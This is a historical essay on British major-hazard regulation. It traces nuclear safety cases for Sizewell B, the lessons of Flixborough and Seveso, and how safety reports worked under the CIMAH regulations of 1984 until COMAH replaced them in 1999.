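Sizewell B, in Suffolk, was the first British power station to use a PWR, but the inspectorate began reviewing PWR safety long before it had a particular station to assess. HSE published a summary of the review in July 1977 and had released a fuller report by the end of 1979. The review found no fundamental safety reason against choosing this type of reactor (Hansard, 1980), but the CEGB still had to make a case for a specific design. In October 1979 the Energy Secretary, David Howell, told the Commons that HSE would not license a PWR unless it was satisfied that the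 reactor could be operated safely (Hansard).

By June 1980 the National Nuclear Corporation, which was responsible for designing the reactor, was preparing a detailed safety case in consultation with the Board. The Board would then consider the case and submit it to the NII (Hansard, 1980). This was sensible in that the designers knew the plant best, but the licensee would be responsible for a case that another company had largely written. Speaking about privatised electricity companies in 1999, John Cowley, an NII deputy chief inspector, asked whether a licensee's staff knew enough "to understand and own the safety case for the plant". The same question applied to the Board's arrangement with the Corporation.

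The Board set out its case in a pre-construction safety report in 1982, and Sir Frank Layfield's public inquiry ran from 1983 to 1985. A nuclear site licence had to follow the minister's consent, and the minister had to wait for the inquiry, so Layfield had no final licensing decision to review. The NII had assessed general safety features of the PWR as part of its work on the Board's case, and it reported its views to the inquiry in depth (Hansard, 1988). The inquiry could test those views and ask what remained to be settled.

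Layfield also examined the NII itself, going further than the inspectors had expected. Williams said that having to explain "what we did and why we did it" considerably improved how the inspectorate made decisions. He thought it most affected the assessment principles and HSE's later guidance on tolerable risk. This suggests that the NII had not previously explained its own reasoning as fully as it could have, although operators had long had to explain theirs to the NII.

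Critchley submitted his thesis in December 1984, while the Sizewell inquiry was still sitting. He admired the NII as a model of engineering inspection but complained that bodies like it lacked accountability and could not measure their own efficiency. He cited Gödel's theorem in support, which is a stretch because the theorem concerns formal systems in mathematics. The practical point doesn't depend on the theorem, since an inspectorate that has approved a reactor cannot easily discover from its own files which faults it missed. Critchley suggested independent appraisal using signal detection theory, which measures how well an observer picks out real signals from background noise. Applied to inspectors, it would count the dangers they missed as well as their false alarms. The inquiry also scrutinised the NII from outside, but differently, by asking it to defend its methods in public.

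The government approved Sizewell B in March 1987, which cleared the way for a licence to build it. By February 1988, five months before Piper Alpha, the CEGB was submitting a detailed safety case for another PWR, at Hinkley Point in Somerset. By then ministers were routinely using the term "safety case" for nuclear stations.

### Old reactors and a small inspectorate

Gronow and Gausden described the people who assessed reactor designs as a "small but expert group". The inspectorate had grown steadily since 1959, and substantially when fuel-processing plants came under licensing in April 1971, but so had its workload. By 1974 it was responsible for nine working power stations, five under construction, a handful of research reactors and the fuel plants. It chose to examine the parts of a design that mattered most for safety rather than check everything. When the PWR work started, the inspectors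 were also evaluating new AGR proposals for Heysham and Torness, and they dealt with the PWR case as information arrived from the CEGB (Hansard's *Reactor designs*).

The inspectors wrote in 1974 that no British nuclear power station had ever had an accidental release with significant effects beyond its boundary. This excluded the Windscale piles, which were not power stations. The Magnox reactors had together operated for just over 200 reactor-years, which is too little to establish how rare a major accident was. If each reactor had a one in a thousand chance of a serious accident every year, there would be about an 82% chance of seeing none in 200 reactor-years.

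The most important surprise from the reactors was that the hot carbon dioxide coolant corroded mild steel parts inside the reactors and boilers much faster than the designers had expected. The operators slowed the corrosion and reviewed what would happen if any of the affected parts failed early. They then repeated the review every year at every Magnox station. No assessment of the design had predicted corrosion on this scale, so the original safety submission could not serve as the final assessment of the plant.

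Ageing raised the same difficulty for the whole station. The Magnox reactors were expected to run safely for 20 to 25 years, but by 1980 their operators clearly intended to run them for much longer. The NII and the industry responded with the periodic safety review, in which the licensee looked for signs of ageing and worked out what the plant needed to keep running safely. The first was at Bradwell in 1987, when the station was 25 years old.

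The Health and Safety Executive's *The United Kingdom's National Report on Compliance with the Obligations* (2001) records that a later long-term safety review of the older station at Sizewell found significant defects in the welds of three boilers serving one reactor. The operator had to repair them before HSE accepted the reactor's return to power. Either earlier inspections had missed the defects or they had grown since, so the earlier safety documents did not describe the plant's actual condition.

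## Why did chemical plants come under major-hazard rules after Flixborough and Seveso?

In the 1960s, nuclear inspectors reviewed reactor designs, but a company could build a large chemical works without satisfying any comparable body that the process was safe. Companies were also building larger plants to reduce the cost of each tonne they made, and kept more flammable and poisonous material in them, often near housing. The Advisory Committee on Major Hazards (ACMH), an expert committee set up after the Flixborough explosion, noted that the capacity of some hydrocarbon plants had increased tenfold in the twenty years before 1975.

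### The warnings of 1967 and 1972

*Developments in the Control of Major Hazards*, by Barrell, credits the Chief Inspector of Factories with the first British warning about the danger to the public, in his annual report for 1967. Britain had been free of major industrial accidents for many years, so the inspectors relied partly on incidents abroad. In 1966, a sphere of liquefied petroleum gas had exploded at Feyzin in France, killing 17 people and injuring 80. The Chief Inspector returned to the subject in 1971, according to *Major Hazards* by Alun Williams, an HSE policy official, but a warning in an annual report did not oblige companies to act.

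In May 1970 the government appointed Lord Robens to lead a committee reviewing the law on safety at work. He had spoken for the Opposition on the nuclear licensing Bill in 1959, and had since chaired the National Coal Board. Officials had wanted to revise and consolidate the law. *Risk, Responsibility and Robens* (Sirrs, 2016) describes how this grew into a much deeper re-examination of the role of the state. The committee's terms of reference also covered dangers to the public from industrial premises.

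The committee's central conclusion was that "negative regulation" by outside agencies had "severe practical limits", as the Australian lawyer Payne (2018) quoted it to Queensland legislators in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*. The committee wanted the state to create the conditions for industry to regulate itself more effectively. When the report came out in July 1972, the Employment Secretary, Maurice Macmillan, told the Commons that it recommended a single framework for the main safety laws and a national authority to run it (Hansard, 1972).

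Major hazards were a difficult case for this philosophy, because people outside the works could die if the company misjudged its own risks. The Robens committee proposed that the new authority's inspection services include a specialist "Major Hazards Unit" to investigate such hazards. It had also found weaknesses in the existing controls. Local authorities licensed about 40,000 petroleum installations under an Act of 1928, but the smaller authorities seldom employed experts, even though some very large installations were in their areas.

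### The pipe at Flixborough

The Nypro works at Flixborough made caprolactam, the raw material for a type of nylon. In a section completed in 1972, cyclohexane, a liquid similar to petrol, flowed through six reactors at 155°C and more than eight times atmospheric pressure. The cyclohexane was about 75°C above its normal boiling point, as The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* points out, so any that escaped would turn to vapour at once.

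On 27 March 1974 staff found the fifth reactor leaking from a crack about six feet long. Managers decided the next morning to remove the reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a pipe, and restart the plant. The Court of Inquiry concluded that the managers saw this as a routine plumbing job (Department of Employment, *The Flixborough disaster*, 1975). The works engineer had left early in the year and Nypro had not replaced him, so nobody on site had both the qualifications and the authority to tell them otherwise.

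The openings were 28 inches across, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. The openings were also at different heights, so workers welded three lengths of pipe into a dog-leg, working from a chalk drawing on the workshop floor. Flexible steel bellows connected the dog-leg to the reactor at each end.

At working pressure, each bellows took a thrust of about 38 tonnes. Because the two ends of the pipe were at different heights, the thrusts were out of line and tended to turn the pipe. The Court calculated the sideways force on each bellows as F = Te/L, where T is the thrust, 2e is the distance between the two lines of thrust, and 2L is the distance between the centres of the bellows. In normal running this force was about 2.8 tonnes, and the bellows were not designed to take any sideways force. The manufacturer's guide clearly warned against this arrangement without proper support,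 but nobody at Nypro consulted it. Nypro tested the pipe for leaks at 9 kg/cm², although the plant's safety valves would not open until the pressure reached 11 kg/cm².

The pipe failed after two months, on the afternoon of Saturday 1 June. It released an estimated 10 to 15 tonnes of cyclohexane, and at about 4.53 p.m. the vapour cloud exploded. The blast killed 28 people on the site, 18 of them in the control room beside the reactors, and injured 36 others there. On a weekday many more people would have been at work. Police recorded 53 casualties outside the site, and hundreds more people had minor injuries. The explosion damaged 1,821 houses and 167 shops and factories. In the village of Flixborough, half a mile away, it damaged 72 of the 79 houses. The authorities temporarily moved more than 3,000 villagers to safety, according to The Press' *U.K. Inquiry Finding* (1975).

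Some experts told the Court that a smaller pipe nearby had burst first, causing a small explosion that broke the dog-leg. The Court rejected this theory because it required a long series of unlikely events, which the Court compared to balancing ten billiard balls on top of one another. HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* still mentions a fire on the smaller pipe as a possible cause. On either account, Nypro had installed the dog-leg without knowing how strong it was.

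### Why did no rule require Nypro to foresee it?

In May 1975 Harold Walker, a junior employment minister, told the Commons he was "astonished to learn" that pressurised processes like Nypro's were apparently not covered by any regulations (Hansard, 1975). The rules on modifying steam boilers did not apply to pressure systems full of dangerous chemicals.

Nypro had about 434,000 gallons of flammable liquids on the site, but the local authority had issued licences for storing only 8,500 gallons, or about 2%. The Court said the missing licences had no effect on the disaster but called such an ineffective system useless. This confirmed the Robens committee's 1972 concern about local licensing.

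The Court described the company, Nypro, as very safety conscious and praised its safety manager, who was preparing a disaster plan. But the plan was for an emergency that worsened in stages. Nobody involved in designing or building the plant had imagined a major disaster happening instantly. This is a problem for self-regulation, since even a conscientious company can only control the dangers it has thought of.

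A written safety report might not have prevented the explosion either. The Court thought the original plant was well designed and created no unacceptable risk, so an accurate report from 1972 would have described six sound reactors, without the dog-leg pipe added later. Somebody would have had to review the change to find the danger. Nuclear licensees already needed approval for modifications that mattered for safety, but that rule depends on somebody recognising that a modification matters, and nobody at Nypro's meeting on 28 March did.

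The Court recommended that companies design and test modifications to the same standard as the original plant, and that a competent person inspect any pressure system holding hazardous materials after a significant change. It was cautious about going further, because the minister had asked only for immediate lessons and promised a separate expert committee on the wider questions. It did say that plants at risk of instant disaster had to be identified, and that measures should then be taken to prevent such a disaster and limit its consequences. The expert committee built its policy around the same three steps.

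### The Advisory Committee on Major Hazards

The Employment Secretary, Michael Foot, announced the committee on 27 June 1974, less than four weeks after the explosion. In July he said he was also setting up a Major Hazards Co-ordinating Unit to develop policy and support the committee (Hansard, 1974). This was close to what Robens had proposed. The committee began work in January 1975 and had four sub-committees by May.

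The first report of the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards, in 1976, was 27 pages long. The catalogue entry in Statewatch's *Advisory Committee on Major Hazards* (1991) lists risk assessment, "notifiable installations" and planning controls among the report's subjects. MacDonald and Varney, in *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999 (COMAH)*, trace the British and European framework to the committee's work and summarise its strategy as identification, prevention and mitigation.

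To identify dangerous sites, the committee proposed a list of chemicals with a threshold quantity for each. Any company that held more than the threshold would have to notify the authorities. For prevention, the operator would work out what could go wrong and how bad it would be, then take suitable precautions. Mitigation was meant to limit the harm from accidents that still happened. Planners would keep housing away from dangerous plants, operators and public bodies would prepare for emergencies, and neighbours would know what to do.

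The safety report developed from the second part of this strategy, since an operator who has to assess the plant can also write the assessment down and send it to a regulator. HSE planned to require this through Hazard Survey Regulations. Any site with at least ten times the threshold quantity of a listed substance would have had to submit a detailed survey of its hazards and precautions. If the threshold for a gas was 25 tonnes, a site with 30 tonnes would only have had to notify HSE, while a site with 250 tonnes would also have had to submit a survey.

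The committee published further reports in 1979 and 1984. By the third report, it listed four elements of control: identification, recognition, elimination of the hazard or reduction of its probability, and assessment and mitigation of the consequences. Separating recognition from identification made sense after Flixborough, because even when inspectors can identify a site from the contents of its tanks, its managers still have to recognise what those contents could do.

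Nuclear licensing may not have been the model for the committee's strategy. The committee's terms of reference covered hazardous installations "excluding nuclear installations", and neither Williams nor MacDonald and Varney mention nuclear practice when they explain where the strategy came from. Both accounts start with factory inspectors and chemical accidents. The nuclear and chemical regimes may be similar simply because any regulator of a complicated plant needs the operator to explain it.

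Walker told MPs in 1975 that the new Health and Safety at Work Act allowed ministers to license premises and processes, and that the committee would consider what conditions licensing would require. The rules that followed relied instead on notification and written reports. One likely reason is that there were far more chemical sites than reactors.

The Notification of Installations Handling Hazardous Substances Regulations 1982 put the first part of the strategy into law. From 1983, operators above the thresholds had to tell HSE where their sites were and give some details of their work. HSE passed the information to local authorities and the emergency services. By the end of 1984, about 1,750 sites had notified HSE. When an MP asked in 1975 about publishing the committee's reports, Walker had rejected the idea that they would list the country's hazardous sites. HSE now had a list, though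 the regulations were not intended to make it public.

Barrell acknowledged that the thresholds were arbitrary. Storing 26 tonnes of butane was little more dangerous than storing 24 tonnes in the same way on the same site, but the cut-off had to be set somewhere, and HSE had limited staff.

### Canvey Island and the use of numbers

A threshold shows that a site is dangerous but not how likely it is to kill anyone. This mattered most where several installations stood close together near homes, as on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary. After the Flixborough report, the island's MP, Sir Bernard Braine, told the Commons that the main national gas and oil pipelines ran side by side there, between a sea wall and the site of a proposed refinery. He asked that the new committee look specifically at the island.

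HSE published two studies of the risks at Canvey, in 1978 and 1981. Both are examples of what is now called quantified risk assessment. Engineers estimate how often each serious failure might happen and how far the resulting fire, blast or poisonous gas would reach, then combine these estimates with the number of people in the area.

In an invented example, a tank fails once in 10,000 years, the wind carries its gas towards a particular street one time in five, and the gas kills half the people there when it reaches them. Each resident's chance of being killed by the tank in any one year is 1/10,000 × 1/5 × 1/2, or 1 in 100,000. Engineers would repeat the calculation for every other tank, pipe and ship that could affect the street and add the results. They could then compare the sources of danger and see which repairs would reduce the risk most.

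Barrell, who worked in HSE's Major Hazards Assessment Unit, called the Canvey reports "seminal" for evaluating major hazards and said they exposed HSE's methods to public scrutiny. Consultants then developed the approach in surveys of the Mossmorran site in Scotland. Planners had made these surveys a condition of planning permission, so at least one developer had to produce a hazard survey before national regulations required one.

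The method also changed HSE's advice on building near dangerous plants. Planning authorities had begun to consult HSE in large numbers in 1976. At first it recommended a wide empty belt around a site, however likely or unlikely an accident was. It later refined the distances according to how far the effects of an accident would reach, and then began to take probability into account. Critics accused HSE of blighting land and damaging the morale of people who lived near the plants.

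The results depended heavily on the estimated failure rates. If the tank in the example actually failed once in 1,000 years, the residents' risk would be ten times higher. Barrell admitted in 1984 that failure data were still scarce and unreliable, and that data on human error were "at best, embryonic". Nuclear inspectors had made a similar complaint about reactor components ten years earlier. The dog-leg pipe at Flixborough is a harder case for the method, because an engineer using average failure rates for pipes would have missed the danger in that one.

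Barrell also thought no single level of risk could be set as acceptable, since acceptability was a matter of judgement. He still wanted the best figures available, so that the people making the decision knew what risk they were accepting.

Nuclear expertise reached chemical safety through this work. By 1984 the Atomic Energy Authority's Safety and Reliability Directorate was carrying out special projects for Barrell's unit under contract. The projects took the equivalent of 17 people's work and cost about £730,000 a year. Farmer had also been at the Authority when he drew his graph of the size and frequency of radioactive releases. These links are better evidence of nuclear influence than any similarity between a site licence and a safety report, but they concern how risk was calculated rather than the legal duty to explain it.

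### Seveso and the European directive

In July 1976 a chemical reaction ran out of control at a plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, and released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic by-product. The cloud contaminated almost 2,000 hectares of land, and more than 70,000 animals died. The land stayed poisonous after the release, whereas the damage at Flixborough had come from a brief explosion. A policy based on explosions and the people near them would therefore have missed much of the harm at Seveso.

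Seveso gave its name to the European Community's 1982 directive (82/501/EEC), but it was not the only cause. Williams also mentions Feyzin and a 1975 explosion at Beek in the Netherlands that killed 14 people. The Seveso Directive required member states to make rules for sites with large quantities of dangerous substances. It put sites into two tiers, with more demanding duties for the upper tier, including a written safety report.

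British officials have claimed much of the credit for the directive. Barrell wrote that the ACMH's reports "helped to form the basis and thrust" of the European approach. Williams said Britain had set out to play a leading part in the negotiations and to get directives as close as possible to its own ideas, and that it had a major influence on the result.

The dates support Barrell and Williams's view that British policy influenced the Seveso directive, since the ACMH published its strategy six years earlier. Both schemes also used quantity thresholds and placed heavier duties on the largest sites, and Britain's planned survey would have covered much of the same material as the directive's safety report. However, Barrell and Williams both worked for HSE and were describing the success of their own organisation's policy. Other governments had their own accidents to learn from and might have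 adopted thresholds and reports without British help.

The directive also differed from what Britain had wanted. It protected the environment as well as people, which MacDonald and Varney describe as a significant departure from the original British proposals. It also left out land-use planning, an important part of the ACMH's strategy. British officials later complained that the text was badly worded and some thresholds were wrong, and they spent years pressing for a review. Britain probably influenced the general design more than the final text, but showing how much would require the negotiating papers or other governments' accounts.

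### The ten years between Flixborough and a duty to report

Parliament passed the nuclear licensing Act 21 months after the Windscale fire, but chemical companies did not come under a general duty to report on their hazards until more than ten years after Flixborough.

The Health and Safety at Work Act was fully in force by April 1975, and Walker told MPs that it already gave ministers very wide powers to make regulations, so a lack of legal power cannot explain the delay. But the organisations that would use those powers were new. History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens* dates the Health and Safety Commission to 1974 and HSE to 1975. Ministers had also passed the wider questions to the ACMH, which had to study the Court's findings before issuing its first report.

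The longest gap was the six years between that report in 1976 and the notification regulations in 1982, which required companies to report what substances they held. Officials had chosen to identify the sites first and ask for surveys afterwards, which was reasonable but slow. They also had many more companies to deal with than the nuclear inspectors did, and the law-making procedure gave those companies a chance to comment. These reasons do not fully explain the delay.

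The last part of the delay began when the European Commission signalled that it would propose a directive, so Britain never introduced its planned Hazard Survey Regulations. Ministers had good reason to wait, since they might otherwise have had to impose one set of duties on industry and then replace it. The directive probably delayed the British duty to report, but it also prevented a British government from abandoning it.

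The CIMAH regulations of 1984 put the directive into British law. They gave most existing sites until July 1989 to submit their reports, so a plant already running at the time of Flixborough could have operated for another fifteen years before its owner had to submit one.

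## What did the 1984 regulations require in a safety report?

Every chemical company covered by CIMAH had to be able to show that it had its major hazards under control. Companies with the largest quantities of dangerous substances also had to write a safety report, prepare for an emergency and warn their neighbours.

Northern Ireland put the same European directive into law through its own regulations, the *Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations (Northern Ireland) 1985*. They numbered the main duties in the same way, but some dates and substances were different. The Department of Economic Development did the job that HSE did in Great Britain.

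Under the general duty in regulation 4, a manufacturer had to "at any time provide evidence including documents" that it had identified its major accident hazards and taken adequate steps to prevent major accidents and limit the harm to people and the environment. It also had to show that its workers had the information, training and equipment they needed to be safe.

This duty did not require the company to send anything to the regulator. If an inspector asked why a vessel would not overheat, the company needed evidence for its answer, but that could be a drawing and some maintenance records kept on file. Regulation 7 separately required a safety report from far fewer companies.

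### Which companies had to write a report?

The requirements depended on the substance, its quantity, and whether the company processed it or only stored it. The table shows how the Northern Ireland thresholds applied to chlorine, a poisonous gas that companies usually keep as a liquid under pressure.

| Chlorine on site | Storage only | Chemical process |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tonnes | No duty | General duty |
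| 30 tonnes | General duty | General duty |
| 60 tonnes | General duty | General duty and safety report |
| 250 tonnes | General duty and safety report | General duty and safety report |

For storage alone, the general duty applied at 10 tonnes or more, and the regulations required a safety report at 200 tonnes or more. For processes, the general duty applied at any quantity if the process could cause a major accident, and the regulations required a safety report at 50 tonnes or more.

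Suppose a distributor kept 120 tonnes of chlorine in one store and 90 tonnes in another, 300 metres away. Neither store reached the 200-tonne threshold for a report, but the regulations counted a company's stores together if they were less than 500 metres apart. The distributor therefore had 210 tonnes and had to write a report. Keeping 11 tonnes less would have removed the requirement and made the site slightly less dangerous.

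In December 1984, Barrell of HSE questioned whether the law should treat processing and storage differently. There is some reason to, because processing involves heat, pressure and reactions and so can go wrong in more ways than storage, but 60 tonnes of chlorine is just as poisonous when it escapes from a store. His butane example of an arbitrary cut-off came from the notification rules, which had a threshold of 25 tonnes for such gases, as the *Notification of Installations Handling Hazardous Substances Regulations (Northern Ireland) 1984* show. The safety report requirement had a similarly arbitrary cut-off, since it applied to a store of flammable gas with 301 tonnes but not to one with 299.

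Some MPs thought the thresholds left out too much. In February 1985 John Prescott, speaking for the Opposition, asked the Commons to annul the regulations. According to Hansard, he told MPs that Flixborough would not have come under the regulations. He lost by 140 votes to 40.

He may have been right about the safety report. Nypro held less than 2,000 tonnes of flammable liquid in total, and the threshold for highly flammable liquids in a process was 50,000 tonnes. The threshold was 200 tonnes for flammable liquids under processing conditions, such as high pressure and temperature, that could create a major hazard. The hot cyclohexane at Flixborough fits that description, so Nypro would have had to submit a safety report if it had at least 200 tonnes in that state. The cloud that destroyed the works contained far less than 200 tonnes. The general duty would have applied to Nypro whatever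 the quantity.

Barrell estimated that about 250 sites in Great Britain, which he called "large-inventory top-tier sites", had large enough stocks to need a report. Another 1,000 or so qualified because they had smaller amounts of very toxic, flammable or explosive materials. The Northern Ireland thresholds for such substances included 1 kilogram of the dioxin associated with Seveso, 100 kilograms of warfarin, which is used as rat poison, and 500 kilograms of some arsenic compounds. The arsenic threshold may be why a good number of timber yards came under the rules. In a 1998 HSE paper, *The Regulators Approach to Assessing COMAH Safety Reports*, Britton expected the next regulations to release many timber treatment sites that used an arsenic preservative.

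Barrell asked whether HSE could justify spending scarce resources on 1,000 safety cases for the small-inventory sites. Prescott worried instead that CIMAH covered too few sites. He said an early study had found 5,000 places in need of some control, the 1982 notification rules had identified 1,600, and CIMAH now covered only 250. In his own area, Humberside, the number had fallen from 42 to 12. Tony Baldry, a Conservative, replied that the general duty applied to many more sites. The minister, Peter Bottomley, said that CIMAH added to the notification rules without replacing them, but he also gave the number of sites as 250.

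It is unclear why Barrell counted 1,250 top-tier sites and the minister counted 250. HSE could exempt a whole class of existing companies from sending in their reports, although they still had to write them. If HSE used this power for the small-inventory sites, that would explain the difference, but neither Barrell nor the minister said HSE had done so.

### What went into the report?

A schedule to the regulations listed what the report had to contain. The chlorine distributor would have to begin with the chlorine's hazards, purity and main impurities, and the methods available for detecting it. It would then have to supply a map of the surroundings, a site plan showing where the chlorine was and how much there was, and a description of the conditions in which the chlorine was normally kept. It would also have to give the maximum number of people on the site and describe the population and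 land use nearby.

The next part covered management. The distributor had to name the person responsible for safety and explain its arrangements for training staff and ensuring that equipment was properly designed, tested, operated and maintained. The last part covered accidents. The distributor had to describe the possible sources of a major accident, the conditions or events that might bring one about, the measures against it and the emergency procedures. It also had to describe the prevailing weather, because wind would carry escaping gas, and estimate how many people on the site might be exposed.

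A company could complete almost all of the schedule without arguing that its precautions were good enough. The entry on precautions required "a description of the measures taken", and nothing in the schedule required an estimate of how often a tank or valve might fail. If the distributor had one shut-off valve where it needed two, it could satisfy the schedule by describing the single valve accurately. It would still have a general duty under regulation 4 to take adequate steps.

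Barrell described the report more ambitiously, calling it "the 'SAFETY CASE'" and writing that it "demonstrates that the necessary degree of protection and control is being exercised". He expected companies to rely on assumptions about how much risk was acceptable. He thought such assumptions were often hidden, and hoped the new duty would bring industry openly into the debate about risk.

Fourteen years later, two other officials, MacDonald and Varney, described the same reports as "mainly descriptive" and contrasted them with reports under the next regulations, which would also have to justify the operator's approach. The schedule supports their reading. Barrell was combining the general duty to provide evidence with the separate duty to write a report. That was a sensible way to write a good report, but the law did not require it. British officials therefore called a chemical company's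 document a safety case before the law required the document to argue for the plant's safety.

### Keeping the report up to date

The company had to write a further report at least every three years, taking account of new technical knowledge and better methods of assessing hazards. It also had to send one in at least three months before making any modification that could materially affect the contents of the last report.

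This rule could have caught a change like the bypass pipe at Flixborough, but only if the managers had recognised that the change mattered.

### Emergency plans and neighbours

Top-tier companies had to write an emergency plan for the site and keep it up to date. The plan had to name the person responsible for safety and the people authorised to act in an emergency. In Great Britain, the county authority wrote a second plan for the area outside the site, using information from the company.

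The company had to tell people who might be affected by an accident about the nature of the hazard, the safety measures and what to do if an accident happened. For the chlorine distributor, this might mean a leaflet telling residents to go indoors and close their windows.

Residents had no right to see the safety report. Prescott complained to the Commons that HSE did not have to give confidential information to the public, and quoted a magazine editorial which pointed out that neighbours could not challenge the company's account of the hazard. He also objected that companies did not have to report to the plant's safety committee or shop stewards. Bottomley answered that safety committees already had a role in law, and that the Health and Safety Commission would soon publish a discussion document on disclosure. Barrell had written that officials were considering changing the secrecy rules.

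The secrecy made the reports harder to check. A longtime plant worker might have known that a valve shown in a report's diagram was stuck, but the regulations gave them no right to see the diagram.

### What could HSE do with a report?

The regulations required a company to send HSE a report at least three months before starting a new top-tier activity. Once the three months had passed, the company could start work whether or not HSE had read the report, and the regulations did not require HSE to accept or reject it.

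If the report left something out, regulation 9 let the regulator demand any further information it reasonably needed to evaluate the hazards. David Crouch, a Conservative MP and chemical company director, called this "the Dickensian opportunity of being able to ask for more". Getting the information could be slow. Under the Northern Ireland version, a company that ignored the demand had a defence in court unless the regulator had also served a formal improvement notice. The company then had until the notice expired to comply, and could appeal.

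HSE could stop a plant only by using its general powers under the 1974 Act. Barrell mentioned prohibition as a last resort where a plant was incompatible with surrounding homes or other buildings. A report might alert HSE to such a problem, but a poor report was not in itself a reason to shut the plant.

In practice, HSE developed something a little like acceptance. According to a question in Hansard (1991), a company could receive a letter confirming that HSE had examined its report and completed selective inspections based on it. HSE would then use the report as a reference document in future inspections. The plant had already been running lawfully without the letter.

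### When were the reports due?

Barrell gave the deadline for existing sites as 1 January 1989, probably from an earlier draft or a faulty copy. Prescott had received two printings of the regulations, one in December and one in January, and noticed that the later one gave companies an extra six months. He suspected pressure from industry. Bottomley blamed a misprint in the explanatory memorandum and said that the signed regulations had been correct. He said the correct date, 8 July 1989, had been in the published text of the European directive since August 1982.

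*The Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards (Amendment) Regulations 1988* support him, because they give 8 July 1989 as the existing date in regulation 7 and replace it with a later one for some newly covered sites.

Whichever date applied, most reports were not yet due when Piper Alpha burned in July 1988. HSE had 331 reports by August 1989. The only earlier count is of the 29 companies that had submitted safety cases by March 1986, so it is unclear how many reports HSE had at the time of the disaster. In 1988 there was little evidence for judging the chemical regime by its results.

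The long deadline applied only to the safety report. Existing top-tier sites in Great Britain had to send HSE basic details and have an on-site emergency plan by April 1985. Off-site plans were due that October, and information for the public by January 1986. A company lost the extra time for its report if it modified an existing plant in a way likely to have important implications for major hazards.

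### How good were the reports?

The best evidence comes from two parliamentary answers in 1991. In May, almost two years after the deadline, a minister said that HSE had examined 325 reports and found that 86, just over a quarter, entirely satisfied the schedule of required contents. By December the number had risen to 104, according to Hansard's *Industrial safety reports* (1991), though some of those reports may have arrived after the original 331.

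These figures could mean that companies wrote poor reports or that HSE was slow to assess them. The May answer suggests poor reports, since HSE had examined nearly all of them and most had not fully passed. The December answer suggests a backlog. It describes an "initial evaluation" of every report, followed by a fuller examination by specialists from several fields, but does not give the number of reports still waiting for the second stage. The figures therefore do not show that three-quarters of the reports had failed.

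We also learn little about a plant from knowing that its report passed, because HSE was checking the reports against a list of mostly descriptive requirements. A complete and honest report could pass even if the site it described was badly protected, and a company could fall short because it had left out the impurities in its chlorine.

MPs had predicted that HSE would struggle with the work. Prescott said that CIMAH would increase HSE's workload fivefold, although the number of inspectors had fallen from 964 in 1979 to 824 in 1984. Ted Garrett, a Labour MP who had worked for the chemical company ICI for twenty years, feared that there would be too few skilled inspectors to enforce the regulations. The slow progress by 1991 is consistent with these warnings, but the answers give no reasons for it.

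David Penhaligon, a Liberal, objected that MPs sometimes came close to "mistaking bureaucracy for safety". He thought that in a disaster people would need an expert within minutes rather than acres of paper. Large companies already employed such experts, but the small storage sites that worried him often did not. Bottomley replied that the aim was to make people anticipate the worst that could happen and prevent it. This is close to Wilkinson's later view that the main value of a safety case lies in preparing it. If so, HSE could miss much of the benefit, because it assessed the document and not what people had learned or repaired while writing it.

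### Did accidents become rarer?

Companies had to notify HSE of any major accident. A major accident was a fire, explosion or escape involving dangerous substances that seriously endangered people or the environment, even if it hurt nobody. Hansard (1993) lists the number notified each year.

| Year | Accidents notified |
|---|---|
| 1985 | 1 |
| 1986 | 7 |
| 1987 | 5 |
| 1988 | 2 |
| 1989 | 3 |
| 1990 | 6 |
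| 1991 | 5 |
| 1992 | 4 |

The list has 33 accidents over eight years, or about four a year. There were 15 in the first four years and 18 in the next four, when most of the reports had come in. This increase does not show that the reports failed, because even at a steady rate of about four a year, chance alone could easily have produced anything from about 9 to 25 accidents in a four-year period. The government also extended the regulations to more sites during these years, which would have raised the count. There are no comparable figures from before 1985, so the list cannot show whether CIMAH as a whole made accidents rarer.

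### Bhopal, Sandoz and the amendments

The government made the regulations on 4 December 1984, in the same week as the disaster at Bhopal in India, where methyl isocyanate escaped from a pesticide plant and killed thousands of people. The European Community amended its directive in 1987 to take account of Bhopal, and Britain amended CIMAH in September 1988. The changes included these thresholds for a safety report:

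| Substance | Original threshold | From September 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Methyl isocyanate | 1 tonne | 150 kilograms |
| Chlorine in a process | 50 tonnes | 25 tonnes |
| Chlorine in storage | 200 tonnes | 75 tonnes |
| Sulphur dioxide in a process | 1,000 tonnes | 250 tonnes |
| Cobalt and nickel powders | 100 kilograms | 1 tonne |

The amendment also added sulphur trioxide to the list, as Barrell had suggested in 1984. It raised the thresholds for cobalt and nickel, where the original list had been too strict.

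Under the new figures, either of the distributor's two chlorine stores would have been enough on its own to require a report. But companies that came into the top tier because of the amendment had a new deadline of 24 March 1992. A site that had stored 100 tonnes of chlorine since before the Flixborough explosion could have waited almost eighteen years after it to submit its first report.

The next change followed a fire at a Sandoz warehouse in Switzerland, which badly polluted the Rhine. The original rules for storage named only a few substances, so a warehouse full of other chemicals could be exempt. Richard Caborn, a Sheffield MP, had pointed out this gap in the 1985 debate. Two months before that debate, a warehouse in his city holding about 70 tonnes of chemicals had burned for six days. Firefighters had no inventory of its contents, and local officials told Caborn that CIMAH would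 not have covered the building.

After the Sandoz fire, the Community extended the directive to cover more storage, and Britain changed its regulations to match. The new rules named more substances, added general categories for others, and required companies to tell the public more. Whether they would have covered the Sheffield warehouse depends on which chemicals made up the 70 tonnes.

*The Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards (Amendment) Regulations 1994* extended CIMAH to further activities so that Britain would fully implement the 1982 directive.

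### What did the 1999 regulations change?

The European Community replaced the directive in 1996, and Britain replaced CIMAH with the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH). HSE had planned for COMAH to start in February 1999, but i-law's *Major accident guidance* gives the start date as April.

MacDonald and Varney explained the old directive's faults: it was complicated, it named more than 170 substances, and governments had applied it unevenly. The new one named 37 substances and relied more on general categories such as "toxic" and "highly flammable". It dropped the distinction between processing and storage that Barrell had questioned, and it covered chemical hazards at licensed nuclear sites, which CIMAH had left out.

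A site could no longer avoid the regulations because it held slightly less than the threshold of several substances. Ansell, Mullins and Voke described the new rule in *The Impact of the New Seveso II (COMAH) Regulations on Industry*. For each substance in the same or related categories, the company divided the quantity on site by the threshold, then added the results. A site with 60% of the threshold for one poison and 50% for another had a total of 1.1, and any total of 1 or more brought it under the regulations.

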